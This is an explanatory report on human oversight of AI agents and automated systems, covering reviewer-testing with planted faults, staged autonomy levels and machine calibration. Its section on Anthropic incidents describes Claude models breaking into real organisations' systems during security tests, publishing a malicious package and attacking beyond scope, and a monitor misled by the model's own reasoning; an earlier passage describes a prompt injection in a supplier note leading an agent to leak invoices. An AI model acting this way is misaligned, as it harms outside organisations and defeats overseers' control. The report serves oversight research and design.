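People and AI together often fail to meet the most demanding standard, which is to outperform the better of the two alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a preregistered meta-analysis in 2024, with methods fixed in advance. According to the abstract on The Living Library, it covered 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the combinations did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g). MIT Sloan reports that combinations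 were most promising for creating content and for tasks at which people outperform the AI.

When the AI is better than the person, a result like this means that adding the person made performance worse, perhaps because people overrule correct answers as well as wrong ones. That isn't always a reason to remove the person, because accuracy counts every error equally, while oversight mainly has to prevent the expensive ones. A reviewer who wrongly holds up ten €20 refunds and rightly stops one €50,000 voucher has made more errors than corrections but has still saved the shop a great deal of money.

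### Evidence on approving an agent's actions

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. One group decided whether to approve each action and blocked 59.6% of the overreach. A second group saw only the ten actions that a model referred to them, including all seven that overreached, and blocked 53.9%.

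A third group first set rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. This group blocked only about 40% of the agent's overreach. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and when the agent asked, they approved two thirds of the overreach. All three groups reported feeling highly in control.

Some of this overreach was mild. Thirty of the 34 people who approved every action let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, and they may have welcomed the call. Excluding that item, their group blocked 68% of the rest. Yan also recruited some of the third group later, without random assignment, so the comparison between groups is less reliable than it would have been under the original plan.

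*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) examines requests that look harmless on their own. In the paper's example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor, an approved recipient, and nothing in the request looks wrong.

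Eighty volunteers made 960 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions, using one of four screens:

| What the approver saw | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
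| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more information. The benefit of the final screen over the log is less certain. The adjusted improvement was 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point deterioration. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with either screen. The statements were always correct in this study, but in real use software would have to find these effects. Hossain and colleagues tested that software separately, and it detected 89.2% of 120 violations.

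A clearer display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, redesigned the record of an agent's work to list the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 people who tested it found errors faster (g = −0.65), but their accuracy barely changed (g = 0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (g = 0.85). With so few participants, these figures are rough. In the team's earlier tests, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had followed a reasonable process.

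Older research on automation was mostly about people who had to take over from a machine that had visibly stopped working. An agent's error may instead be one plausible request among many good ones, and newer experiments show that the design of the request strongly affects whether people catch the error. Speed, confidence and a feeling of control also proved to be poor substitutes for counting errors. None of these experiments followed people who review the same system for months. Such reviewers may know the work better than volunteers do, but they may also have stopped reading the requests.

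### The objection that oversight rules protect bad systems

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and technology scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that the evidence suggests people can't do what these policies ask, and that the policies make matters worse by legitimising flawed systems. An agency can answer criticism of a benefits algorithm by pointing to the official who signs off each decision, and when the algorithm harms somebody, the agency and its supplier can blame the official. Gaube and colleagues similarly warn about arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

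The recent experiments only partly support the first step of this argument, because people in Hossain's study stopped 45% of the unsafe actions even with the short description. But the argument about legitimacy can hold even if reviewers catch some unsafe actions. An agency that assumes they catch nearly all of them will approve systems it would otherwise reject, and 45% is low enough for that to matter.

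One reply is to require evidence that oversight works, as Green's own proposal does. An agency would first have to present this evidence and justify using the algorithm. The public would then review the case, and the agency could adopt the system only with democratic approval. The order matters because a test of reviewers can't show that a system is fair, since officials might catch every departure from a benefits rule that is itself unfair.

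Other fields already require proof that oversight works. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues note that the US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport X-ray screens to see whether staff spot them. Clinical laboratories have to process samples whose results the regulator knows but the laboratory doesn't. Pistillo and colleagues, who work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, propose similar tests for AI companies, where software monitors most of the agents' work and passes a small part of it to people. Apollo has tested some of that software with planted failures, but no company has published a comparable test of its human reviewers. Gan and Gan note that the EU's AI Act requires competent overseers but doesn't specify how to verify their competence when AI does the routine work.

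### Planting faults that fit the technology

A *seeded fault* is a known error that someone introduces to see whether the oversight catches it. The faults should resemble the errors this particular system is likely to make, so the record of its technical characteristics is the place to start. For the letting agency's repair agent and the shop's refund agent, they might include:

| Characteristic | A fault to plant |
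|---|---|
| Written rules | An urgent case that no rule covers, ranked as routine |
| Learned model | A wrong ranking of a message in slang, with high confidence |
| Probabilistic output | A plumber for a dead socket, after many correct bookings for the same problem |
| Linked models | A translation without the word "not", and a booking that follows from it perfectly |
| Continued learning | Complaints about damp that sink a little lower in the ranking each week |
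| Open-ended tools | A voucher email to an approved list that the agent has filled with the wrong customers |

Someone other than the reviewer plants the faults among ordinary work. The reviewer should know that tests happen but not when, since people behave differently if they suspect a test. The software must stop every planted action before it takes effect, so that a missed fault doesn't send a plumber to fix an electrical socket. If the system acts with the human out of the loop, the tester instead feeds faults to the automatic checks, then sees whether the scheduled review finds the ones they missed.

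Three results matter: the share of faults caught, the time taken to intervene, and the number of false alarms.

A catch counts only if it comes in time, so a faulty booking that the letting agency's manager spots after the 30-minute deadline is a miss. Pistillo and colleagues suggest separately timing the stages from action to alert, alert to review, and review to remedy. In an incident OpenAI disclosed, the monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours, so a faster alert would have saved very little time.

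False alarms matter because a reviewer who refuses everything catches every fault. Gan and Gan combine the two rates in a standard measure from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(share of faults caught) − z(share of good cases stopped)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, and a d′ of 0 means that the reviewer can't tell faulty cases from good ones. For the totals from Hossain's experiment, d′ is about 1.26 with the short description and 1.77 with the final screen. So the final screen helped people tell unsafe actions from safe ones, and didn't just make them more suspicious. A small test can't measure d′ precisely. In Gan and Gan's example, 100 faulty and 100 good cases give a standard error of about 0.25, and raising the number of good cases to 400 reduces it to 0.16.

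The tester should record what reviewers do as well as what they say. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of programmers working with an agent, distinguishes between how thorough people think their oversight was, what they visibly did to check the work, and whether they found and fixed the planted defect. In *EduPanel*, too, noticing an error did not always lead to acting on it. The experts often disagreed with the AI's planted errors, but they revised their own ratings in only 21% of those cases, compared with 17% when the AI was right.

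### Why 59 faults

Suppose a reviewer misses 5% of faults. The chance of catching any one fault is 0.95, the chance of catching two in a row is 0.95 × 0.95, and the chance of catching *n* in a row is 0.95 to the power of *n*. The chance of catching every fault is 5.1% for 58 faults and 4.8% for 59.

A reviewer who misses 5% or more would therefore have less than a 5% chance of catching all 59. If the reviewer does catch them all, the result supports a miss rate below 5% with 95% confidence. (This describes how rarely the test passes a bad reviewer. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance this reviewer is good.)

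For any miss rate *m*, the number of faults needed is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − m)

rounded up, which is roughly 3 divided by *m*. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), on measuring the time that AI saves, uses the same approximation to decide when an organisation can stop reviewing a kind of work. In its own experiment, an AI system drafted 140 briefs without an error, which supports an error rate below 2.1%.

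| To support a miss rate below | Faults needed with no misses | Faults needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

A test that allows no misses will often fail a good reviewer. Someone who misses 1% of faults has a 55% chance of catching 59 in a row. If the organisation instead plans a test of 93 faults and allows one miss, the same person has a 76% chance of passing.

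Whoever runs the test has to choose the plan beforehand. A reviewer who misses 5% of faults has a 22% chance of passing the 59-fault test at least once in five attempts. For the same reason, a run of 59 catches picked out of a longer record is much weaker evidence than 59 catches in a planned test.

The calculation also assumes that the faults are independent. Fifty-nine copies of one wrong refund test little more than a single fault. The miss rate must also stay the same during the test, which it won't if half the test faults arrive on a quiet morning and the real ones come during a cold snap. If three people share the 59 faults, the result describes the group and may hide one person who misses many.

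Planted faults have to be as hard to spot as real ones. Both *Counting the Bandages* and Pistillo and colleagues warn that such tests can overstate how much people catch. Part of the problem is that real faults are rarer. If the shop plants 59 faults among 600 refunds, about one in ten is faulty, whereas the system's real error rate is one in 500. Planting 59 faults at the real rate would take 29,500 refunds, or about three months of work. A compromise is to spread the faults over several weeks and treat the result as the best the reviewers are likely to do.

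Real errors can show whether planted faults are hard enough to test reviewers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests recording whether people found each defect during review, after review, or only once the work was in use. If reviewers catch every planted fault but customers keep reporting real ones, the planted faults are too easy to catch.

A model that keeps learning may start to make errors unlike those planted in the first test, so the test has to be repeated with new faults. A small organisation may never have enough work to plant 59 faults in. The letting agency could plant 29 and accept a weaker result, or run a practice session with old messages, though its manager would then know it was a test.

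### What to change when a test fails

Participants in most of the experiments above would have failed within the first few faults. People who let through 24% of unsafe actions, the best result in Hossain's study, would miss about 14 of 59 faults. A failed test is still useful if the tester finds out where each miss happened, ideally by going through it with the reviewer soon afterwards.

If the reviewer never saw the evidence, the screen needs to change. A sensible first step is to show the original instructions and the exact action, given how much they helped in Hossain's experiment. If the reviewer saw the evidence and didn't recognise the fault, they may lack practice. US rules for nuclear reactor operators offer a model. According to Gan and Gan, operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to stay active, pass an operating test every year, and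 complete 40 hours under supervision if they fall short. Each month, the letting agency could have its manager rank a batch of messages without the agent.

Reviewers who could recognise the fault but trusted the system may misjudge how often it fails. *Counting the Bandages* tested this with AI reviewers. When the prompt gave an error rate of 3% but the true rate was 30%, the reviewers looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs reached the client with a wrong figure. When the prompt gave the true rate, they looked something up in every review and no wrong figure reached the client. People may react differently, but telling them the measured error rate takes almost no effort.

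If reviewers noticed the fault and let it pass, or stopped it too late, the likely causes are a lack of authority, a slow procedure or too many cases. More training won't help with any of these, so the organisation has to change the oversight plan.

The organisation can also tell reviewers to stop more of the doubtful cases. In Gan and Gan's illustration, a reviewer who wrongly stops 5% of good cases catches half the errors, and an equally skilled reviewer who wrongly stops 20% of good cases catches 79%. For the shop, a 20% rate would hold up about 2,000 good refunds a month, which is tolerable only if somebody can release them quickly.

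After any of these changes, the organisation needs to retest the reviewers with faults they haven't seen. If they fail again, it should stop relying on them to catch that kind of error, and either block the action in software or remove the tool that makes it possible.

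## Raising, lowering and reviewing the level

An organisation may want to give its system more freedom if its reviewers catch the planted faults, and may have to give it less if they keep missing them. Zheng and colleagues designed ExxonMobil's method so that the level can go up or down. The company's data-repair system could drop from acting under supervision to only recommending repairs, then move up again once the tools for undoing a bad repair have matured. Nobody would have to rate the system's capability again, because only what it is permitted to do would have changed.

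### From silent running to acting alone

A cautious organisation raises the level in stages. The online shop could introduce its refund agent like this:

| Stage | Evidence needed to move on | Who decides | How to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running: staff handle the refunds, and the agent records what it would have done | 300 decisions checked by someone who hasn't seen the agent's answers, with no serious error | Head of refunds | Switch the agent off |
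| Approval: the agent proposes each refund | Few corrections, from reviewers who also catch planted faults | Finance director | Hide the proposals again |
| Veto: each refund goes out after an hour unless somebody cancels it | Few cancellations, and enough time to cancel on the busiest day | Finance director | Require approval again |
| Alone, up to a fixed amount per refund and per day | To stay here: clean random samples and independent checks | Finance director, at each renewal | Hold all payments, then restore the veto or approval |

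Silent running can expose faults that earlier tests missed. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model at a Toronto children's hospital that uses ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which will need surgery. On images held back from its training data, the model had an AUC of 0.90, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The team then ran it on new patients for five months without showing clinicians the results. The AUC fell to 0.50, and the model flagged every kidney.

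The team first suspected differences in the patients, who were younger than before and had a different mix of left and right kidneys, but adjusting for this hardly helped. The main cause was that the training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Converting them raised the AUC to about 0.85. Since the team had used these patients to find the fault, it ran a second silent trial on new patients, where the retrained model's AUC was 0.91.

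*High Time for Pathology AI* points out that a silent run can test a tool's accuracy, reliability and speed on incoming cases, but not whether it saves anybody work. A silent run also can't show whether people will follow bad advice, since they don't see the tool's output. It is further limited for an agent that works in several steps, because it can't show how a customer would have answered the agent's first email.

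At the approval stage, the obvious evidence is how often people correct the system. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) uses this as the main test for raising an agent's level, one skill at a time. The share of outputs that people correct has to be below a set limit and lower than three batches earlier, and a person has to authorise the change. If corrections later rise too far, the software lowers the level automatically. The agent then has to qualify again and get a new authorisation.

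The published formula requires an agent's correction rate to improve, so an agent that nobody has needed to correct would never move up, because its rate can't fall below zero. A low, steady rate ought to be enough. Weber and Taneja also acknowledge that few corrections may mean the reviewers have stopped checking, and they recommend occasionally planting errors. Their small pilot tested how to restore an agent's quality after a change of topic, but didn't test whether the promotion rules prevent harm.

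*AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for deploying agents, requires three things: a demonstration that the technology can support the level; permission under the law, contracts and company policy; and an accountable decision to accept the remaining risk. None of these can replace another, so good evidence alone doesn't settle the decision. In the table, the finance director makes the later decisions because the head of refunds would gain most directly from a smaller workload.

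### What 3,000 faultless runs prove

If the refund agent handles 3,000 refunds without an error, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 0.1%, by the same calculation as for the 59 planted faults. A single error would raise that limit to about 0.16%, and even a true rate of 0.1% would mean ten errors a month. The shop has 3,000 refunds every nine days, but if the tenants of the letting agency's forty flats send in five repair requests a week, the agency would need more than eleven years to receive 3,000.

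The figure holds only for the same system doing the same work in the same conditions. Nine days in March are weak evidence about the week after Christmas. Rare cases are a bigger problem. If one refund in a thousand involves a stolen card, the 3,000 will include about three of them. Handling all three correctly supports only the conclusion that the error rate for such cases is below 63%, so the shop has to test them separately.

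Someone must also have checked the runs. Customers rarely report being refunded €50 too much, so a lack of complaints doesn't necessarily mean the refunds were correct. If reviewers were approving each refund at the time, the shop should count the agent's proposals as they were before any corrections. Otherwise the record shows how well the agent and its reviewers did together, when the agent will soon be working without them.

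### Changes that void the record

| Change | Why the old record may not apply | What to retest | Level in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model or version | It may make different errors, even if it makes fewer | Every function, with fixed cases, new planted faults and a short silent run | The old version carries on, or the new one needs approval |
| Continued learning | The record covers many versions, most of which no longer exist | Fixed cases and a fresh sample before each version goes live | Unchanged if the version passes; otherwise restore the last one that did |
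| New tool | The agent can do things it couldn't do before | Everything the tool allows, and a sample of the old work | Approval for any action that uses the tool |
| New site | The inputs, equipment and people differ | A silent run there, and how fast local staff can intervene | Silent at the new site, unchanged at the old one |

The Toronto model failed in the hospital that had developed it, so moving a model to another hospital calls for at least as much caution. There is no agreement on how much retesting such a move requires. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review of silent trials in healthcare that found no formal guidance on how to run them.

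The number of test cases the shop needs depends on the error rate it wants to claim. About 300 cases without an error support a rate below 1%, which may be enough to let a new model propose refunds for approval. If the shop let the old model act alone because its error rate was below 0.1%, the new model needs 3,000 error-free cases of its own before it can act alone.

Testing the new model takes less work if the shop has kept its old requests with the right answers, because it can run them through the model overnight. The supplier must not have trained the model on these requests, and the shop also needs some recent ones.

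A change control plan can set the tests for planned updates in advance. After an unplanned change, such as a supplier replacing the model without notice, the level should be suspended until somebody has tested the new version.

### Triggers for review and demotion

The organisation should choose its triggers before it raises the level, while nobody has a reason to argue about them. For the refund agent, they might be:

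- *Drift*: the mix of requests or decisions moves outside the range seen in testing. Someone checks a fresh sample within two days.
- *More overrides*: staff cancel or correct more refunds than usual. The agent goes back to needing approval.
- *A failed independent check*: the bank's records don't match the refunds the agent reported. Payments stop at once.
- *A near miss*: somebody catches a large error by luck or at the last minute. The shop treats it as an error that got through.

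The override trigger needs some tolerance, or the level will keep going up and down by chance. If staff normally override 2% of refunds, and six or more overrides in a batch of 100 trigger a demotion, about 1.5% of batches will trigger one by chance alone. If the true rate rises to 8%, the first batch has an 82% chance of triggering a demotion. A sudden fall in overrides is also worth checking, since staff may have stopped reading the refunds they approve.

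Weber and Taneja note that overrides can increase because the agent has got worse, because people do the work differently, or because they judge the results differently. If the cause is a stricter refund policy at the shop, restoring last month's model won't help. It is still sensible to lower the level first and find the cause afterwards. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, similarly lowers an agent's level automatically when a test or live data show that a measure has passed its limit, for example after a model upgrade.

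Automatic demotion can suddenly leave reviewers with 300 requests a day. The shop should send them only as many as they can handle and let the rest wait.

### Handover between levels

For a while after a change, people may not know which level is active. Suppose a failed check on a Friday evening moves the refund agent from acting alone to needing approval. The requests go to a manager who thinks the agent is still paying refunds by itself, and about 800 customers wait until Monday. It is worse if a reviewer wrongly believes that every refund still needs approval, because they may leave a doubtful one for later and the agent will pay it in the meantime.

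The screen should show the active level for each function, when it last changed and who is responsible now. The person taking over should confirm this information, and until they do, the agent should hold its payments. The shop also needs a rule for refunds already in progress, such as returning them to the queue. It can schedule any increase for the start of a staffed shift, but an automatic demotion may happen at any time, so it has to work with nobody in the building.

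Rehearsing the switch to the lower level every few months would show whether it works and whether staff can still handle refunds themselves.

### Four incidents at Anthropic

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. In these tests, a model has to find hidden data on a simulated network. The models worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in the released products. Removing these safeguards is standard when testing what a model can do. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

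Anthropic's September assessment describes what each model did. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. An internal research model broke into an unrelated organisation's system, then stopped when it realised the system was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

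Letting the models act alone was reasonable on a sealed network, where they could harm only a simulation. Once the network was open, the same level of autonomy put real companies at risk, and nobody knew the conditions had changed. Anthropic believes the incidents wouldn't have occurred if the tests had been isolated as intended. A level of autonomy is appropriate only for specific operating conditions, so somebody has to check that those conditions still exist.

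According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had largely relied on the configuration as its only layer of defence. It paused the tests and changed the rules before restarting them. Testers must now verify the isolation before every evaluation, and prompts must state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of describing the environment. In the company's own tests, a live monitor blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person.

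The configuration mistake only partly explains the incidents. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called the first three incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had believed that the real systems were part of the exercise. By September, the company had concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous.

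An assessor should also test what a system does when its operating conditions fail. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a UK AI Security Institute test that deliberately allowed internet access. Mythos 5 still went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs. Anthropic's pre-release tests had never combined mixed signs about whether the setting was simulated or real with a task that had no permitted solution.

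A check isn't independent if it accepts the system's own account of the situation. The company also ran its monitors on the records of the incidents. One that reviews actions afterwards flagged only about 1% of what Mythos 5 did, because it classed everything as simulated based on the model's written reasoning. Without that reasoning, it flagged about 50%.

These cases also show that an absence of known incidents is weaker evidence of safety when nobody has searched thoroughly. The two affected organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. The company's first search, of about 141,000 test runs, missed the fourth incident, which dated from January. A later search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. In March, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. It agreed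 that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. The January incident doesn't refute METR's judgement of the released model, because it involved an early version running without safeguards.

### Earned autonomy and the pressure to raise levels

The case for earned autonomy is that the alternatives are worse. An organisation that never raises the level keeps its reviewers checking work that no longer needs their attention, and one that starts at the highest level trusts a system it hasn't tested. Weber and Taneja's rules, whatever their flaws, at least require the organisation to state what evidence it wants.

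The worry is that levels only go up in practice. Familiarity can raise a level without anyone deciding to raise it. Claude Code users, for example, approved everything automatically about twice as often once they had experience. Commercial pressure also pushes levels up, because raising a level saves money immediately, while lowering it costs money now to prevent harm that may never happen.

Anthropic's September assessment includes an example of similar pressure in training. The company trained two versions of Mythos 5, one without some exercises that teach a model to accept limits. That version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version and now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. The decision didn't concern a level of autonomy, but a committee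 setting one could easily have to weigh a clear gain in usability against weak evidence of a problem in the same way.

ExxonMobil and Anthropic are counterexamples. ExxonMobil keeps both of its systems one level below what they could do, and Anthropic stopped its tests. It is unclear how typical these cases are, because *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how healthcare organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models.

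Waiting to raise the level may also reduce output less than managers expect. Bordone simulated quality inspection on a Bosch production line for hydrogen injectors in a master's thesis from the Politecnico di Milano, *An Integrated Model for the Performance Evaluation of Manufacturing Systems*. The inspection starts with a fixed rule, and a learning model later begins to influence its decisions. Switching after 2,240 parts instead of 840 cut the total risk from wrong decisions by about 3.5%, while output fell by less than 1%. The early switch temporarily increased missed defects, and the line's later performance never offset that increase.

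The result depends on the weight given to each kind of error. Bordone gave false alarms a weight of 0.22 and missed defects 0.78. If false alarms have a weight above 0.27, the early switch is better. With equal weights, waiting increases total risk by 18%. The false-alarm weight is uncertain because the thesis gives the extra time for a false alarm as 0.147 minutes in one place and 0.417 in another. The shorter time would reduce the weight to about 0.09 and strengthen the case for waiting.

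Bordone concludes that the timing of the switch is a decision about risk, not productivity. That fits the comparison of early and late switching, but whether to switch at all affects both. A line that kept the fixed rule throughout had 26% less total risk over the simulated period than one that switched after 1,540 parts, but it produced 11% fewer injectors. Bordone assumed the learning curves instead of measuring them in a factory, so the method is more useful than the percentages. Another manufacturer could apply it to its own error rates and costs before deciding when to switch.

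An organisation can counter the upward pressure by giving each level an expiry date. If the finance director doesn't renew the refund agent's permission by 1 June, the agent needs approval again. Somebody then has to produce evidence to keep the higher level, which would otherwise stay in place until somebody objected. For this to work, the shop has to keep enough trained reviewers, even in months when the agent doesn't need approval.

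## A machine calibration system assessed from start to finish

The two measuring machines described at the start calibrate themselves every night. Calibrating a machine means comparing what it measures or makes with something already known, then correcting the difference.

Machines need calibration because temperature changes and friction cause errors. A milling machine can be a quarter of a millimetre shorter when cold than when warm, according to Heiss's *Factor 10 more precise* (2025), and some customers want parts accurate to a hundredth of a millimetre. Manufacturers have to fly in a specialist to recalibrate a machine, which can take hours and cost several thousand dollars in downtime and service. That estimate comes from *Unique deep reinforcement learning platform combines the best of human and machine* (2018), a press release from Bonsai, an AI start-up that sold an alternative.

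### PlatinA: an assistance system with an uncertain level

PlatinA is a research project at Magdeburg-Stendal University of Applied Sciences in Germany that develops software for small and medium-sized manufacturers. Its white paper of April 2026, PlatinA's *IIoT-Plattform für assistierte Fertigungsprozesse*, describes a system that calibrates the force sensors built into a grinding machine. Specialists used to do this by repeated adjustment, and production stopped each time. The new system works in five steps:

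1. It measures deviations in the process and records the state of the machine and its surroundings.
2. It computes new parameters, drawing on past calibrations.
3. It sends the parameters directly to the machine's controller.
4. It takes check measurements.
5. It repeats the process if necessary.

The project reports that this cut calibration time by an average of 70% and made the results more consistent. The white paper doesn't give the number of calibrations behind the average, or the accuracy before and after, so a buyer can't tell how good the faster calibrations are.

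The project calls this a calibration assistance system, which sounds like human support. But the software sends its parameters straight to the controller, and the white paper doesn't say whether an operator confirms them first. The level depends on what happens between steps 2 and 3:

| What the operator does | Level |
|---|---|
| Reads the suggested parameters and enters them by hand | Human support |
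| Sees the parameters and must press "apply" | Human in the loop |
| Sees the parameters and has a minute to cancel | Human on the loop |
| Presses "start" and comes back when the system has finished | Human out of the loop |

Direct transfer seems to rule out the first row. The other three fit the white paper. Pressing "start" doesn't count as approval, because the operator hasn't seen the parameters yet. Step 5 complicates this, since an operator might confirm the first set of parameters while the system applies later sets by itself, which would leave the human out of the loop in the later rounds.

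The word "assistance" doesn't show whether a system acts without an operator's decision. *Assistenzsystem für effiziente Maschinenabnahme* (Frisch, Ströbel et al., 2025) uses it for a planned system that supports a machine's operator and learns from them. PlatinA's entry for Hannover Messe, an industrial trade fair, mentions assistance systems alongside embedded computers that perform tasks autonomously. In an example from Microsoft's *How manufacturers put autonomous systems to work*, an AI recommends raising the pressure in an extruder, and the same recommendation can either be left to the operator to decide on or take effect automatically. An assessor of PlatinA should therefore ask to watch one calibration from start to finish.

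### The Siemens trial

American Machinist's *Calibration Provides Real-Life Proof of AI Potential* describes how Siemens and Bonsai taught a controller to recalibrate a real machine tool, a five-axis Hermle C42. Calibration gets more complex with each axis. Siemens engineers divided the task into lessons and set the rewards, and a neural network learned by trial and error in a simulation. After six months of work, a research centre in Virginia tested the results on the machine. It estimated that the most successful models calibrated the machine more than 30 times faster than a human expert, to within two microns (µm, thousandths of a millimetre).

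The figure describes the most successful of several models, so it doesn't indicate typical performance. The trial also took place in a test environment and didn't show how the controller would perform over months of production.

Microsoft's later account, *Autonomie für industrielle Steuerungssysteme* (2020), gives different figures. It reports that the manual process took 20 to 25 steps and more than two hours, while the AI system reached two microns in four or five steps and 13 seconds. That would make the AI system over 500 times faster, whereas a 30-fold improvement would cut two hours to four minutes.

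The two accounts may give times for different things. A total of thirteen seconds allows about three seconds per step, which seems short if the machine moves its axes and takes a measurement each time, so the figure might cover only the computing or come from the simulation. The number of steps fell only about fivefold, so by either account, most of the speedup came from making each step faster. A buyer should ask when timing started and stopped.

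Neither account specifies who would approve a correction in normal production. Microsoft explains that a company can use such a controller to advise its operators or let it make decisions directly, so this system's level isn't fixed either.

### One level, five technologies

Suppose a factory has decided to run its calibration with the human out of the loop. It still has to choose a technology. *Industrial autonomous systems* (Müller, Müller and colleagues, 2021), a survey of about 200 publications, distinguishes a broad sense of autonomy, the absence of human intervention, from a narrow one that also requires the system to cope with uncertain conditions. A fixed rule is autonomous only in the broad sense. The OECD's levels follow the broad sense, so all five versions below have the same level.

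Most of the published trials are about *tuning*, which changes how a controller reacts, whereas calibration in the strict sense corrects what a sensor reads or where a tool goes. The two are similar enough to compare usefully, because in both the system takes a measurement, calculates a setting, applies it and checks the result.

### A fixed rule and an optimiser

A fixed rule converts a measurement into a correction the same way every time. The Siemens controller that Heiss describes accepts a table of corrections for each situation and adds the relevant correction to the coordinates before the machine mills.

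The rule works only if the controller correctly detects which situation it is in. If a faulty temperature sensor showed a cold machine as warm, the controller would skip the correction, and parts could be off by up to a quarter of a millimetre. They would all be off in the same direction, so measuring one finished part would probably reveal the fault. As with the formula machine, one full test before use is enough until something changes, such as a move to a hotter hall. Between tests, engineers mainly have to check the sensors.

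An optimiser searches for good settings instead of looking them up. Khosravi, König and colleagues (2020), in *Safety-Aware Cascade Controller Tuning Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization*, tested one on an axis that moves the wheel of a grinding machine. It works like this:

1. The optimiser tries a few settings and measures how far the axis strays from its intended position.
2. From these results it estimates how well every other setting would work, and how uncertain each estimate is.
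3. For each candidate, it multiplies the improvement it expects by the probability that the axis will stay within a set limit on overshoot.
4. It tries the candidate with the highest product, adds the result to its data, and continues until further trials promise little improvement.

In simulation, the optimiser's combined error score was almost half that of relay tuning, a standard fixed rule that calculates the settings from one response of the machine. But the optimiser needed about 96 trial runs on average, while relay tuning needed one. On the real machine, Khosravi and colleagues halved the largest overshoot with 46 experiments. They used 15 to collect the optimiser's first data, 26 to find the settings at which the axis started to vibrate too much, and only five for the search itself.

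The optimiser only estimates which settings are safe, so it can fail by exceeding the overshoot limit. In simulated searches of 50 trials, it typically did so once. A more cautious method typically stayed within the limit but finished with a score about 6% worse.

The system can also pick a setting that is safe only during the test. On the real machine, the best setting was right at the edge of the safe range. The team tuned the axis without grinding anything, and the load from real grinding could have made that setting unsafe. They added a penalty for settings close to the danger point, which moved the chosen setting further inside the safe range. They also warn that the limits may be wrong if the machine changes physically between tunings.

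False readings cause a different failure. In *Learning to Do or Learning While Doing*, Kaiser, Eichler and colleagues (2023) used an optimiser to adjust five magnets that steered and focused an electron beam on a screen in a particle accelerator at the DESY research centre in Hamburg. Whenever the beam fell outside the camera's field of view, the software calculated a false position and the optimiser learned from it. The optimiser could then settle on settings that kept the beam out of view. The team added a fixed penalty for a missing beam, but the optimiser still had to try settings more or less at random until the beam reappeared.

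These failures leave traces in the log, such as a chosen setting at the edge of its range, an exceeded limit or a search that runs much longer than usual. The controller should enforce the limits whatever the optimiser requests. Searches should run with no part in the machine, and somebody should test the chosen setting under a working load before production restarts. After a repair, the factory has to find the danger point again. It can't yet rely on software to detect when that is necessary, since *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) still lists safe tuning and detecting changes that call for retuning as directions for research.

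### A frozen model and one that keeps learning

Kaiser and colleagues compared their optimiser with a neural network trained beforehand on the same task. They trained the network for six million steps in a simulation with randomly varied conditions, then froze it. The frozen network still adjusted the magnets in response to readings from each new beam, but the same readings always produced the same adjustment.

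| | Frozen model | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Learns | Before use, in simulation | During use, on the real machine |
| Closer to the target in simulation | 96% of 300 trials | 4% |
| Closer to the target on the accelerator | 13 of 22 trials | 9 of 22 |
| After a false reading | Usually recovered in a few steps | Struggled to recover |
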